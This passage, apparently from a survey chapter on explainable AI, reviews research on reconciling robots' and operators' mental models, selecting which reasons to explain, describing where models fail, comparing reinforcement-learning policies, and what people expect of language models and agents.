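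People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones, so Tang and colleagues don't take the stated trust at face value. They convert a trust level τ into a probability *p* with a formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risks:

τ = pᵞ / (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)^(1/γ).

A lower γ means a greater distortion. With γ = 0.85, a trust level of 0.6 corresponds to a probability of about 0.62.

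The update divides the candidates into those that agree with the argument and those that don't. The first group receives a total probability of *p* and the second receives 1 − *p*. Within each group, the candidates' probabilities stay in the same proportions to one another.

For example, suppose the rescue robot tells the commander, "The passage is blocked, so I have to go round." The commander's trust in this statement is 0.6. The commander then replies, with 90% certainty, that the passage is clear. These figures come from Tang and colleagues' abstract example.

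| What the commander may believe | At the start | After the robot's argument | After the commander's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage blocked, robot has to go round | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.083 |
| Passage blocked, robot needn't go round | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| Passage clear, robot has to go round | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |
| Passage clear, robot needn't go round | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |

Only the first belief agrees with the robot's argument, so it gets a probability of 0.62, and the other three split the remaining 0.38 equally, at about 0.127 each. After the reply, the two beliefs in which the passage is clear share 0.9. The other two share 0.1, keeping their earlier ratio of 0.62 to 0.127.

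The robot now has good reason to talk about the passage first. But the rule sets the probability of the latest argument to *p* regardless of what came before, so if the commander had insisted five times that the passage was clear and then once said "possibly blocked", only the last remark would count. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the rule assumes people's statements are consistent and well calibrated. They also note that a low trust level doesn't show which part of an argument the person doubts.

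The method was tested with 150 people from Prolific, 143 of whom gave usable responses. Participants discussed with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each round they rated their trust in the assistant's argument and chose one of five replies, whose wording indicated how certain they were. They then ranked four views of the venue by how likely they thought each was. After two rounds, 44 participants chose to stop and 99 chose to go on to a third.

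The researchers compared each person's ranking of four views with the ranking their method predicted. The correlation was at least 0.75 in 55% of cases, compared with 46% to 50% for three simpler versions of the method. With four views and no ties, a correlation that high means that the two rankings were identical or differed by one swap of neighbours, which would happen by chance one time in six. The method therefore predicted people's rankings much better than chance, but only modestly better than the simpler versions did.

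Average trust in the assistant also rose each round, reaching 0.66 in the third. Tang and colleagues count this as a success, although rising trust is desirable only if the assistant is right. The study covered one topic, and the system did not use its estimates to choose what to say next.

### When the operator may be right

All these methods use the operator's answers to adjust the explanation but never the plan, even though a commander who is 90% sure that the passage is clear may be right.

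Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models*, assume that neither side starts with the full picture. The human and the robot each have their own understanding of the task and their own expectation of what the other will do. Reconciliation is complete when both expectations are accurate enough:

d(what the human expects of the robot, what the robot will do) < ε, and
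d(what the robot expects of the human, what the human will do) < ε,

where *d* measures the distance between two ways of behaving and ε is the tolerance. This asks for more than an MCE does, since each side must be able to predict the other. It still doesn't require either of them to be right. Two partners who both believe that a blocked passage is clear can predict each other perfectly.

A conversation starts when the human interrupts, or when the robot sees the human do something unexpected and asks about it. A large language model identifies which facts each side is missing from what the human says. If the robot is missing something, a language model updates the robot's planning model and the robot describes the change. If the human is missing something, the robot supplies the fact and asks them to repeat it in their own words, since they might otherwise say "yes" just to be polite.

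Moorman and colleagues propose an experiment in which a person and a robot prepare a dinner party, each knowing things the other doesn't. Their paper reports no participants or results. After each exchange, they would count the facts on which the person's model differs from the robot's, and those on which it differs from the truth. In the planned version, both would start with true but incomplete beliefs, so the experiment would test whether partners can pool their knowledge, but not whether they can settle a disagreement.

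The wheelchair-mounted robot in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) puts a similar idea into practice. It has no stored M_O. Instead, it works out the relevant difference from the user's question. Someone who asks "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" evidently believes that the robot knows what such a cup is, can see this one and is able to grasp it. A language model picks out the action and the object, and the program checks these beliefs in turn:

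1. Is this kind of object in the robot's database? If not, the robot says that it doesn't know the object.
2. Can the robot already carry out the action? If so, there is no real disagreement, and the robot says that it can.
3. Has the robot detected such an object in the scene? If not, it says so.
4. Is the action waiting for an unmet precondition? If so, the robot names the precondition. If not, it says that nobody has trained it to do this.

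The program needs to estimate only the part of M_O that the operator's question reveals, which is far less than a full planning model. But this works only if the operator asks. An operator who is mistaken about the robot and hasn't noticed will receive no explanation.

The user can then correct the robot, as in the drawer example. If the robot still can't find an object after moving for a better view, the user can steer the gripper to it, and the robot records its position there.

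The developers ran the tests themselves, with no outside participants. They ran two sequences of household tasks on the real robot, using a thermos, a mug, an apple and some toys that were new to it. They then used a simulated copy for the 40 episodes: 13 with an undetected object, 11 with an unmet precondition and 16 that called for a suggestion for how to recover. A language model given the camera image but not the robot's records scored considerably lower than the robot's 78% to 100%, so the robot's correct answers did not come from common sense alone.

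One of the developers and a language model graded the answers and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement). The developers added the model as a second grader to guard against their own bias, but the same model had produced the answers. They also report that small language models can misinterpret adjectives. In an early trial, one concluded that a "greenish mug" was in view because there was a green apple.

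Even when the user is right to object, the system may correct the wrong thing. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, give the example of an app that recommends a run to someone who replies, "I don't want to go running because it is raining." The right correction depends on whether the app failed to notice the rain, or knew about it but not that this person prefers not to run in it, or that they refuse to.

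Their solution is a dialogue that traces the recommendation back to its source. The app states the goal, the action and the circumstances it considered, and the user picks out the part that is wrong. What happens next depends on where that part came from:

- If it follows from facts that the app treats as certain, the app shows the smallest set of facts behind it, and the user deletes the false one.
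- If it was an assumption, the app asks what it should have assumed instead. If it had considered that alternative but ranked it lower, the user can change the ranking.
- If the app has no rule that would lead to the alternative, the user says when it should apply.
- If a rule exists but something prevents its use, the app shows the obstacle, and the user can remove it or trace it back further.

The explanations here are meant to let the user inspect the app's reasoning, not to persuade them that it is right. Wolff and colleagues have not yet tested the dialogue with users. They also point out that users should not be able to change some of an agent's knowledge, because they might stop the agent from working or make it unsafe. For Fetch, the rule that the arm must be tucked before moving would be an obvious candidate for protection, even if the operator is sure it wastes time. Wolff and colleagues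 leave open how a designer should protect such knowledge and how the agent should explain to users that they can't change it.

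## Selecting what to tell users of a predictive model

A system that classifies reviews or recommends films also has to choose what to tell its operator, whom researchers in this field call the user. It can select from the features that influenced a prediction, the facts and rules behind a conclusion, or the kinds of input on which the model tends to fail. As with Fetch, a good choice depends on what the user already thinks. But a predictive model has no plan to justify and rarely comes with a list of preconditions and effects that a program could compare with the user's beliefs, and the methods for these models offer no guarantee like the one for an MCE.

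A selective explanation, in this sense, presents only some of the available reasons, chosen for the person who receives them. Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase for a way of saving computation by choosing which inputs get a compute-intensive explanation, a choice that does not consider the user's beliefs.

### Filtering an explanation by relevance

*Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) builds on Miller's point that people select a few causes when they explain something. In its framework, people first look at a small sample of cases and indicate which features matter to them. A simple model then learns from these answers to predict which parts of each new explanation the user would want to see, so that the system can emphasise them.

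What the user would want depends on what the explanation is for, and Lai and colleagues suggest three goals:

- *Relevance* favours reasons that the user considers important for the task, such as the word "masterpiece" in a film review.
- *Abnormality* favours reasons that the user would find surprising. An engineer debugging a classifier wants to see the features it should not have used.
- *Changeability* favours reasons that the user can do something about. Someone refused a loan can make fewer credit enquiries more easily than they can greatly increase their income.

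Lai and colleagues tested only relevance. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the help of a language model. The researchers had trained the model on 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85.2% of the time. The original explanation highlighted the ten words that had influenced the prediction most, in blue if they counted towards a positive review and in red if they counted towards a negative one. The selective explanation greyed out any of these words that the user would probably consider irrelevant.

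In the first study, 118 participants judged the same 20 reviews. The AI was wrong about half of these reviews. One group saw the original explanations. The other two groups saw selective explanations based on input they had given beforehand on ten other reviews. One of these groups wrote down the words they thought were important, and the other agreed or disagreed with the words the AI had highlighted.

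Neither kind of selective explanation significantly changed people's accuracy or how often they accepted wrong predictions. Both made the AI seem more useful and easier to understand, but giving input also made the work more mentally demanding. People who reacted to the AI's highlights supplied 52 words on average, while those who had to come up with words themselves supplied only 11. Their ten most common choices included no negative words, and the filter trained on their answers often greyed out useful words such as "best".

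Participants' mistakes in this study were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews, so in a second study, with 161 participants, Lai and colleagues gave half the groups a random selection of reviews, again with the AI wrong on half of them. These participants gave no input. The filter instead used the majority opinion of the people who had reacted to the AI's highlights in the first study. The table shows the results for the random selections.

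| | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Correct predictions accepted (implied by the other figures) | 93.6% | 95.1% |

Most of the gain came from people rejecting wrong predictions, which they had many chances to do because the AI was wrong half the time. At this AI's normal error rate of about 15%, the same behaviour would improve accuracy by about three percentage points instead of seven. Selective explanations again brought no improvement on the 20 reviews from the first study, so the effect depends on which cases people see.

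Participants in the second study also felt that they understood the AI better with selective explanations, but they did not find it more useful. Lai and colleagues conclude that the higher usefulness ratings in the first study came from having a say in the explanations rather than from the explanations themselves.

### Stating what the user is least likely to know

*Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a system tell the user whichever of its reasons that user is least likely to share. This is almost the opposite of a relevance filter. The proposal is for systems that reason with explicit facts and rules, such as a household robot.

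In their example, a robot has to store a birthday cake until the evening. The cake must stay cool and is too big for the fridge, so the robot puts it on the cool patio. The user expected to find it in the hallway and asks why it is outside. "Because it has to stay cool" is true, but the user already knows that. They don't know that the patio is cooler than the hallway. Another user might know about the patio but not that the cake is too big for the fridge, and would need a different answer.

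The user hasn't mentioned the hallway, so the robot doesn't know the foil. It instead looks at how much *support* each of its facts and rules has, meaning evidence from past interactions that this user shares that fact or rule.

| Support | For a fact | For a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The user told the robot | The user explicitly endorsed it |
| Medium | The robot knows that the user has perceived it | The robot knows that the user has followed it |
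| Weak | The user has agreed with it in the past | The robot has followed it and the user did not object |
| None | No evidence | No evidence |

The robot states whichever fact or rule behind its decision has the least support, which here is the temperature on the patio. Spillner and colleagues compare this with two common ways of choosing a reason. One is to state the last step in the reasoning, which would tell the user that the cake needed an alternative to the fridge. The other is to state the most specific rule, which would tell them that the cake was too big for the fridge. Neither explains why the robot chose the patio over the hallway.

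A reason's lack of support is only a rough sign that it will surprise the user. In a new household, the robot has no history with the user and so no basis for choosing between its reasons. Even later, it may have no evidence that the user knows something obvious, because the subject never came up. A user who didn't object to a rule may not have noticed the robot following it. Spillner and colleagues acknowledge that several reasons may have no support, that users change their minds, and that there may be more than one point of disagreement. Their method also doesn't check whether the chosen fact would make the decision sensible to the user, which is the central test in model reconciliation.

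Spillner and colleagues report no implementation or user study. In the closest test, *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) described unexpected actions by a kitchen robot to 33 people from academic institutions. In one scenario, the user asks the robot to load some cups into the dishwasher, and it goes there without picking them up. Each additional point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied by 3.3 the odds that a participant wanted an explanation.

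Participants also rated how useful they found six types of explanation:

| The explanation gives | Mean usefulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| the key circumstances | 4.38 |
| the key circumstances and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| its overall goal | 1.59 |
| a specific action | 1.53 |

For the dishwasher, a key circumstance is that the robot can't open the door while holding the cups. The ratings support leaving out everything else, but the researchers had decided in advance which circumstances were key. The study therefore doesn't show whether a program can work out what would surprise a particular person.

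Wang and colleagues wrote a program that predicts which of a robot's actions will surprise the user, not which facts will. For each action, it keeps a set of actions that the user expects to come next. If the robot's next action isn't in the set, the program treats it as surprising, gives an explanation, and adds the action to the set.

### Describing where the model fails

A user also has to decide when to rely on a model. Someone who believes that a bird classifier is equally good at identifying all birds will accept its mistakes about woodpeckers, and explaining one prediction at a time may never correct that belief. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tell users about such weaknesses through *behaviour descriptions*, which are short statements of how the AI performs on one kind of input, such as how often it confuses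 two species.

The researchers tested the idea on 225 people, who each did one of three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Within each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's predictions, and a third saw the predictions and behaviour descriptions. The researchers scripted the AI's answers to 30 items. Ten of these came from two weak areas of five items each, and the AI got two right in one area and one in the other. It got 19 of the remaining 20 right. Participants were told that it was 90% accurate overall, but it was right on 22 of the 30 items, or 73%. The third group saw a description whenever an item belonged to a weak area.

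For reviews and birds, people given the AI's predictions and descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. The difference was not significant for satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Descriptions did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of the tasks compared with giving people only the AI's predictions.

The descriptions helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's predictions did worse on these than people with no AI, and the descriptions removed this disadvantage. On fake reviews, however, the descriptions made no significant difference in the areas where the AI was weak. Since a review could only be genuine or fake, participants could have been right seven times out of ten in those areas by giving the opposite of the AI's answer, but they evidently didn't do this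 consistently. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions made people aware that the AI was unreliable but didn't make it clear enough what to do about it.

Cabrera and colleagues chose the weak areas themselves. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, use an algorithm called IntegrAI to find them and describe them in words. It looks for places where people's current habits of relying on the AI lead to mistakes:

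1. Collect examples with known answers. For each one, record the AI's answer, the answer a person gives alone, and whether people rely on the AI when they have it.
2. Convert each example into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar examples close together.
3. Search for a region of similar examples where one instruction, either "use the AI" or "ignore the AI", would prevent many mistakes.
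4. Add the best region to the list, assume that people will now follow its instruction, and search for the next one.

The score for a region N is its gain:

G(N) = Σ [loss from people's current habits − loss from following the instruction],

where the sum covers every example in the region. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the gain is the number of mistakes avoided. Suppose a region contains 100 pictures of highways at night. People's current habits lead to 30 mistakes, and always using the AI would lead to 12, so the gain is 18. A region where the AI is terrible but people already ignore it has no gain, so the algorithm leaves it out. The algorithm also limits the size of each region and can require the same instruction to be right for most of the examples in it.

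A language model then describes each region, using 15 examples from inside and five from outside. The program checks the description by finding the outside example that fits it best and the inside example that fits it worst. It gives these to the language model as counterexamples, prompts it for a new description, and repeats the process. In one case, the first description mentioned a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. After the program found a busy city street outside the region, the language model revised the description to specify an uncongested highway.

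Users learn the regions through *onboarding*, a short course before they start work. In each lesson, they try an example, find out whether they and the AI were right, and then see the region's description and the recommended instruction. They repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred pictures, with 50 people in each condition. In the second, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, with help from the language model GPT-3.5. Some participants also saw the recommended instruction on screen as they worked.

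| Accuracy | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| With onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| With on-screen recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| With both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Onboarding significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights compared with using the AI without onboarding (adjusted p = 0.042). It had no effect on exam questions, where on-screen recommendations may have done harm, although the evidence for that is weak (adjusted p = 0.10). Another version of onboarding for traffic lights, which used regions from an older method and gave no descriptions, reached 80.4% accuracy, which was not significantly better than no onboarding. The study did not directly compare the two versions, so it doesn't establish how much the new regions and descriptions contributed.

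Mozannar and colleagues suspect that onboarding failed on exam questions because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the participants, and because its explanations often revealed when it was unsure. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons. They first checked whether language models have weaknesses worth teaching, using two measures:

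- *Coverage* is the share of all the model's errors that belong to a group.
- The *error ratio* is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

They looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least one answer in three wrong. On a set of school maths problems covering 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a newer model, had only one, with 11.2% of its errors. Both models are now old. The comparison suggests that this kind of teaching becomes less useful as models improve, because fewer of their errors fall into groups that a person could learn to recognise.

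They then tested whether programs could find the known groups, scoring descriptions from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). IntegrAI's best average was 3.25. Showing a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common did better in most cases, with a best score of 4.47. Users in the original study may therefore have learned inaccurate descriptions. One likely cause of bad groupings is that embeddings tend to reflect a question's subject rather than how the model fails. *ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses this by also embedding the model's answer and the result of checking it, so that similar mistakes are grouped together.

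Stringham and colleagues also questioned using accuracy to measure whether the teaching worked. A user may know that the AI is bad at statistics but still accept its answer because they can't work out a better one. The researchers therefore repeated the exam-question study with 20 people, using the original descriptions, and asked only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the AI would fail. This is evidence of better simulatability, though the participants saw the same questions before and after, and the study had no untaught comparison group.

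The averages also hide large losses on some subjects. On elementary maths, people's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 60% to 92%, but it fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People had apparently applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. So even an accurate description can mislead users who can't tell where it applies.

One remedy is to keep showing users evidence as they work. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI, recommends showing users where the AI has succeeded and failed in each subject so far, instead of relying only on a summary given beforehand. This record would give users results to interpret, unlike the on-screen recommendations that Mozannar and colleagues tested.

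### Short or thorough?

The kitchen-robot study favoured short explanations, but a larger study found the reverse. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Alikhani and their colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 698 people. Each participant read about a decision by an AI system, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it. A *complete* explanation listed all the causes. Others named only a few causes and made a comparison, for example with a person who got the opposite result or with what the user would have needed for a different outcome.

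Overall, the complete explanation came first for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness and general preference. People found it harder to pick out the important information in it, but felt that it helped them most in understanding the decision.

The main exception was the loan refusal, where people preferred to hear what would have got them the loan, or how they differed from a successful applicant. For a delayed journey, a comparison with the user's normal trip did about as well as the complete explanation. These results and the kitchen study may mean that a short explanation works well when the user has a specific question. The owner of the kitchen robot wants to know why it ignored the cups, and the loan applicant wants to know what to change. Someone who receives a film recommendation may have no particular question, and so no obvious reason to prefer one fact to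 another.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of length, because every short explanation also made a comparison and the complete one did not. Some participants said they disliked being compared with other people. The best test of length is between two explanations that both described someone with the same outcome. One gave all the causes, while the other gave only a few and came last on every measure.

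These ratings also concern imaginary situations. Ahn and colleagues did not measure how well people understood the decisions, and they note that perceived understanding may differ from actual understanding. For actual decisions, the film-review experiment offers better evidence for trimming an explanation. However, trimming helped only with the random selections, and the "removed" words were still legible in grey.

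### Does selecting what agrees with the user hide errors?

In the film-review experiment, the relevance filter made the AI's wrong predictions look less sensible, although a filter that favours reasons the user already accepts could have the opposite effect. When the AI was wrong, only 35.9% of the words highlighted in the original explanations pointed to the right answer. The filter raised this to 43.5%. In one positive review, the AI had counted words such as "this" and "to" as negative. A good filter greyed them out, and the remaining words gave a better picture of the review.

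This worked because the participants knew which words mattered. Most fluent readers can tell whether a review is positive, so the reasons they considered irrelevant were often mistakes by the AI. Lai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the benefit would remain if the people providing input knew little about the task.

Loans are a harder case because a filter trained on users' opinions could hide grounds for a complaint. Many of Ahn's participants preferred explanations that mentioned factors they already believed in, such as income. Across the loan and film scenarios, 32 comments dismissed demographic details such as gender, age or marital status as useless, unnecessary or irrelevant to the decision. If a bank's model penalised applicants for being unmarried, a filter trained on these opinions would play down marital status and leave income, so the refusal would look reasonable to the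 applicant.

A filter can also remove what the user most needs to learn. If a medical model has picked up a real warning sign that a doctor doesn't know about, the doctor may well consider it irrelevant. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the benefit of AI assistance depends partly on how much the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's. An explanation that shows only the overlap makes it hard for the user to tell whether the AI has added anything. They may take its prediction as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence they had already considered.

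The abnormality goal suits such cases better, because it highlights the reasons that a relevance filter would play down. Lai and colleagues warn that hiding the other reasons loses information about how the model works, and for debugging they suggest keeping the whole explanation and adding highlights to it. A designer could also exempt from the filter any feature that strongly influences the prediction, however irrelevant the user thinks it is. The film-review experiments never hid the irrelevant words completely, so they can't show whether people caught the AI's errors because the relevant words stood out or because the greyed words revealed what the AI had got wrong.

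## Explaining learned agents and language models

Fetch's explanations came from comparing two lists of preconditions and effects. A robot that learned its behaviour by trial and error has no such list, and neither does a language model. Training produces a large set of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule like "moving requires a tucked arm". Both kinds of system can still puzzle an operator, so researchers have tried to build explanations from people's reactions to a system, samples of its behaviour, and testable predictions about it.

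### Learning which statements remove surprise

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) learn from people's reactions instead of using a written M_O. They describe tasks as *Markov decision processes*, the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. This description gives the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward for each step, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The agent follows a *policy*, which assigns an action to every state.

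The paper concentrates on explaining behaviour that the operator has just watched. In principle, the robot could reveal facts until its whole policy was optimal in M_O, but a policy covers far more states than an operator could review. If M_O were known, a set of facts would be complete when some optimal policy in the updated M_O had more than a very small probability of producing the watched behaviour.

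In the paper's example, a warehouse robot carries boxes to a dispatch chute and sometimes visits a station that serves as both its charger and the inspection point for fragile boxes. A new employee sees one of these detours and wonders why the robot made it. Facts about the action may not help. If the robot replies that the station recharges it, an employee who thinks the battery is full still won't understand the detour.

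The method works as follows:

1. Write a set of messages about the task and give each one a cost.
2. Show people the robot's behaviour after a random selection of messages, and ask whether each step makes sense.
3. Train a program to predict these answers from the step and the messages.
4. To explain new behaviour, find the set of messages with the lowest value of

(cost of the messages) + α × (number of steps predicted to remain surprising),

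where α sets how much a surprise matters. Suppose each message costs 1, α is 2, and the detour contains one surprising step. Saying nothing costs 2. If the message "Fragile boxes need inspection at the station" removes the surprise, it costs only 1, so the robot gives it. With an α of 0.5, silence would cost 0.5 and the robot would leave the employee puzzled. An MCE search never makes that trade, because it requires the plan to become optimal in M_O however long the explanation is.

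To test whether people's reactions are regular enough to learn, Sreedharan and colleagues recruited 45 people on Mechanical Turk. They taught everyone the same basic facts about the warehouse, then showed them eight runs of a robot with a full battery and a fragile box. Between runs, participants received one of seven messages, in random order. The researchers excluded the seven people who found nothing odd in the first run. They used the other 38 people's answers to train a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. It scored an average of 0.935 on answers held back from training.

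The tree predicted that one message, that fragile boxes need inspection at the station, would be enough to explain the detour. The MCE also includes the fact that this box is fragile, but people could apparently infer that from the detour. Such inferences made a shorter explanation possible here, though they can also invalidate an MCE, as they did for Fetch. A method that learns from people's reactions can learn to account for these inferences without anyone describing them.

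The score of 0.935 is hard to interpret without knowing how many steps people found surprising. If surprises were rare, a program that called every step expected would also score well. The researchers also didn't test the chosen messages on new people. The method assumes that a new operator starts with much the same beliefs as the people who supplied the labels, and that the order of the messages doesn't matter. The method is "model-free" only on the operator's side, because someone still has to write the messages, which in the study came from a readable description of the warehouse. The search doesn't require the messages to be true, so it could also choose false ones.

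### Showing where two policies disagree

When nobody can write the messages, an operator can still learn by watching the agent, but choosing what to watch is difficult. An earlier algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS picks states where the agent's choice matters most. It looks for a large gap between the *Q-values* of the best and second-best actions, which are the agent's estimates of the long-term reward for each action in a state. But if two good agents have the same critical states and act alike in them, their clips will look alike, even if the agents differ everywhere else.

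*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) compares two agents directly. Its algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent act and checks at each step what the other would have done. When their choices differ, the algorithm follows each agent separately for a few steps, records where each ends up, and returns to the first agent's path. It later repeats the process with the roles reversed, because each agent reaches different parts of the environment.

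This produces too many disagreements to show, so the algorithm ranks them by

importance = |V(where the first agent ends up) − V(where the second ends up)|,

where V adds together both agents' valuations of a state, after putting them on a common scale. If the agents value the first endpoint at 0.9 and 0.8 and the second at 0.4 and 0.3, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. If two cars overtake on different sides and then reach the same position, the importance is 0, however strongly each agent preferred its own side. The summary shows the five most important disagreements, leaving out near-duplicates.

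Amitai and Amir tested the summaries by asking 74 people to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a game about getting a frog across a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, and the other two averaged 55,000 and 50,000. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS clips did significantly better on all three pairs than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

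A second study asked 45 people which of two simulated drivers had a certain preference, such as keeping its distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS had a significant advantage over HIGHLIGHTS in only one comparison, and that was mostly luck. The HIGHLIGHTS clips of one driver happened to show it only in the right-hand lane, which was the other driver's preference. Some DISAGREEMENTS clips were also misleading by chance, because they showed a driver that liked to keep its distance driving fast with an empty lane ahead, which made it look less careful than it was.

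These summaries show that two agents differ, but leave the operator to work out what each one prefers. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) builds on the same method. It collects the states that each policy reaches a fixed number of steps after a disagreement and uses them to compare the agents' preferences.

### Can users tell whether an update helped?

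The two policies may also be an old and a new version of the same agent. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, gave people an agent that collects coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. Participants watched it, corrected its moves, and then decided whether to accept an updated policy. The system chose the update from six policies trained in advance, picking one that agreed with the person's corrections, so the update could still play worse elsewhere.

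The study analysed data from 280 people in four groups. One group was told only that the agent had changed, and the system adopted every update for them. The other three groups saw the old and new policies side by side, one on the board where they had given feedback, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The researchers call this last condition *salient contrast*.

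| | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Judged helpful updates correctly, on the feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Judged harmful updates correctly, across all 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

The same board was better for showing whether the agent had learned the lesson, but people who saw it were right less often than chance about updates that made the agent worse overall. This bias towards accepting updates matters because a user who accepts every update will often be right. In the group with automatic updates, 65% of the changes improved the average score across boards. Solomon and colleagues also cite earlier research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had reduced its performance.

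Satisfaction was a poor guide to which display worked. The three groups that saw demonstrations were about equally satisfied with them, rating the same board 4.98, salient contrasts 4.90 and random boards 4.61. People who saw the same board gave it higher ratings for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. But people who saw salient contrasts ended up with better agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for random boards and 8.11 for automatic updates.

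However, the system had to score both policies by the user's preferences to find the most revealing board, and the researchers had fixed those preferences in advance. A system that can do this could report each policy's average score instead of showing demonstrations. The demonstrations are most valuable when the user cares about something the score leaves out, but then the system may also pick the wrong board because it relies on that score.

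### What people expect of language models

An operator's expectations of a language model matter even before the operator receives any explanation, because they determine which tasks the operator gives it. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise from one of a model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks.

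For most randomly chosen pairs, seeing one answer didn't change people's expectations about the other. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, on people's judgements to predict which pairs would change their expectations. It scored 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while GPT-4, prompted with ten examples, scored 0.64. BERT's predictions suggested that people were more likely to revise their expectations after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

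Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates to ask how well people's expectations matched eight real models. If b is a person's confidence that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

A larger α penalises misplaced confidence more heavily. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when their confidence is at least α/(1 + α), which is 99% for an α of 99. The table shows normalised averages for five of the models.

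| | Relies on the model at 50% confidence | At 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.388 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best for the relaxed user and worst for the cautious one. At 99%, the score mostly measures how much people doubted a model on the questions it got wrong. A stronger model gets more first answers right, which raises people's confidence on later questions, including those it will get wrong. Llama-2 (70B), for example, correctly calculated an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic.

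The differences in the right-hand column are small, the models are old, and the confidence figures come from BERT rather than from people watching these models. The theoretical result is more durable. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question, but if it leads users to trust it with all of mathematics, they may get more wrong answers from it than from the first.

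Agents that act on a user's behalf are harder to explain, because the user also needs to know what the agent will do and what it needs from them. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or decide how to spend a personal budget. None had used such an agent before. They managed most of the tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy, but many didn't know what the agents could do or how much detail to give. Some asked for only the first step, planning to continue from there, but the agent treated that step as the whole task.

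One misunderstanding is close to a model difference in the earlier sense. Operator asked users to "take over" so that they could sign in to a slide-making website and then hand back control, but some thought it was asking them to make the slides. One sentence explaining the request would probably have cleared this up. Fourteen of the 31 users also ran into at least one operational error. Operator usually froze without a message, which gave them nothing to ask about. Some didn't realise that anything had gone wrong, and others blamed the website or themselves.

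Newer experiments suggest that people's opinions of a model are poor evidence of how well they understand it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one of six language models after reading a description of its abilities that was accurate, overstated or understated. Changes in people's impressions of the model depended on whether it had met their expectations and how confident they had felt using it, but their performance on the tasks did not predict these changes.

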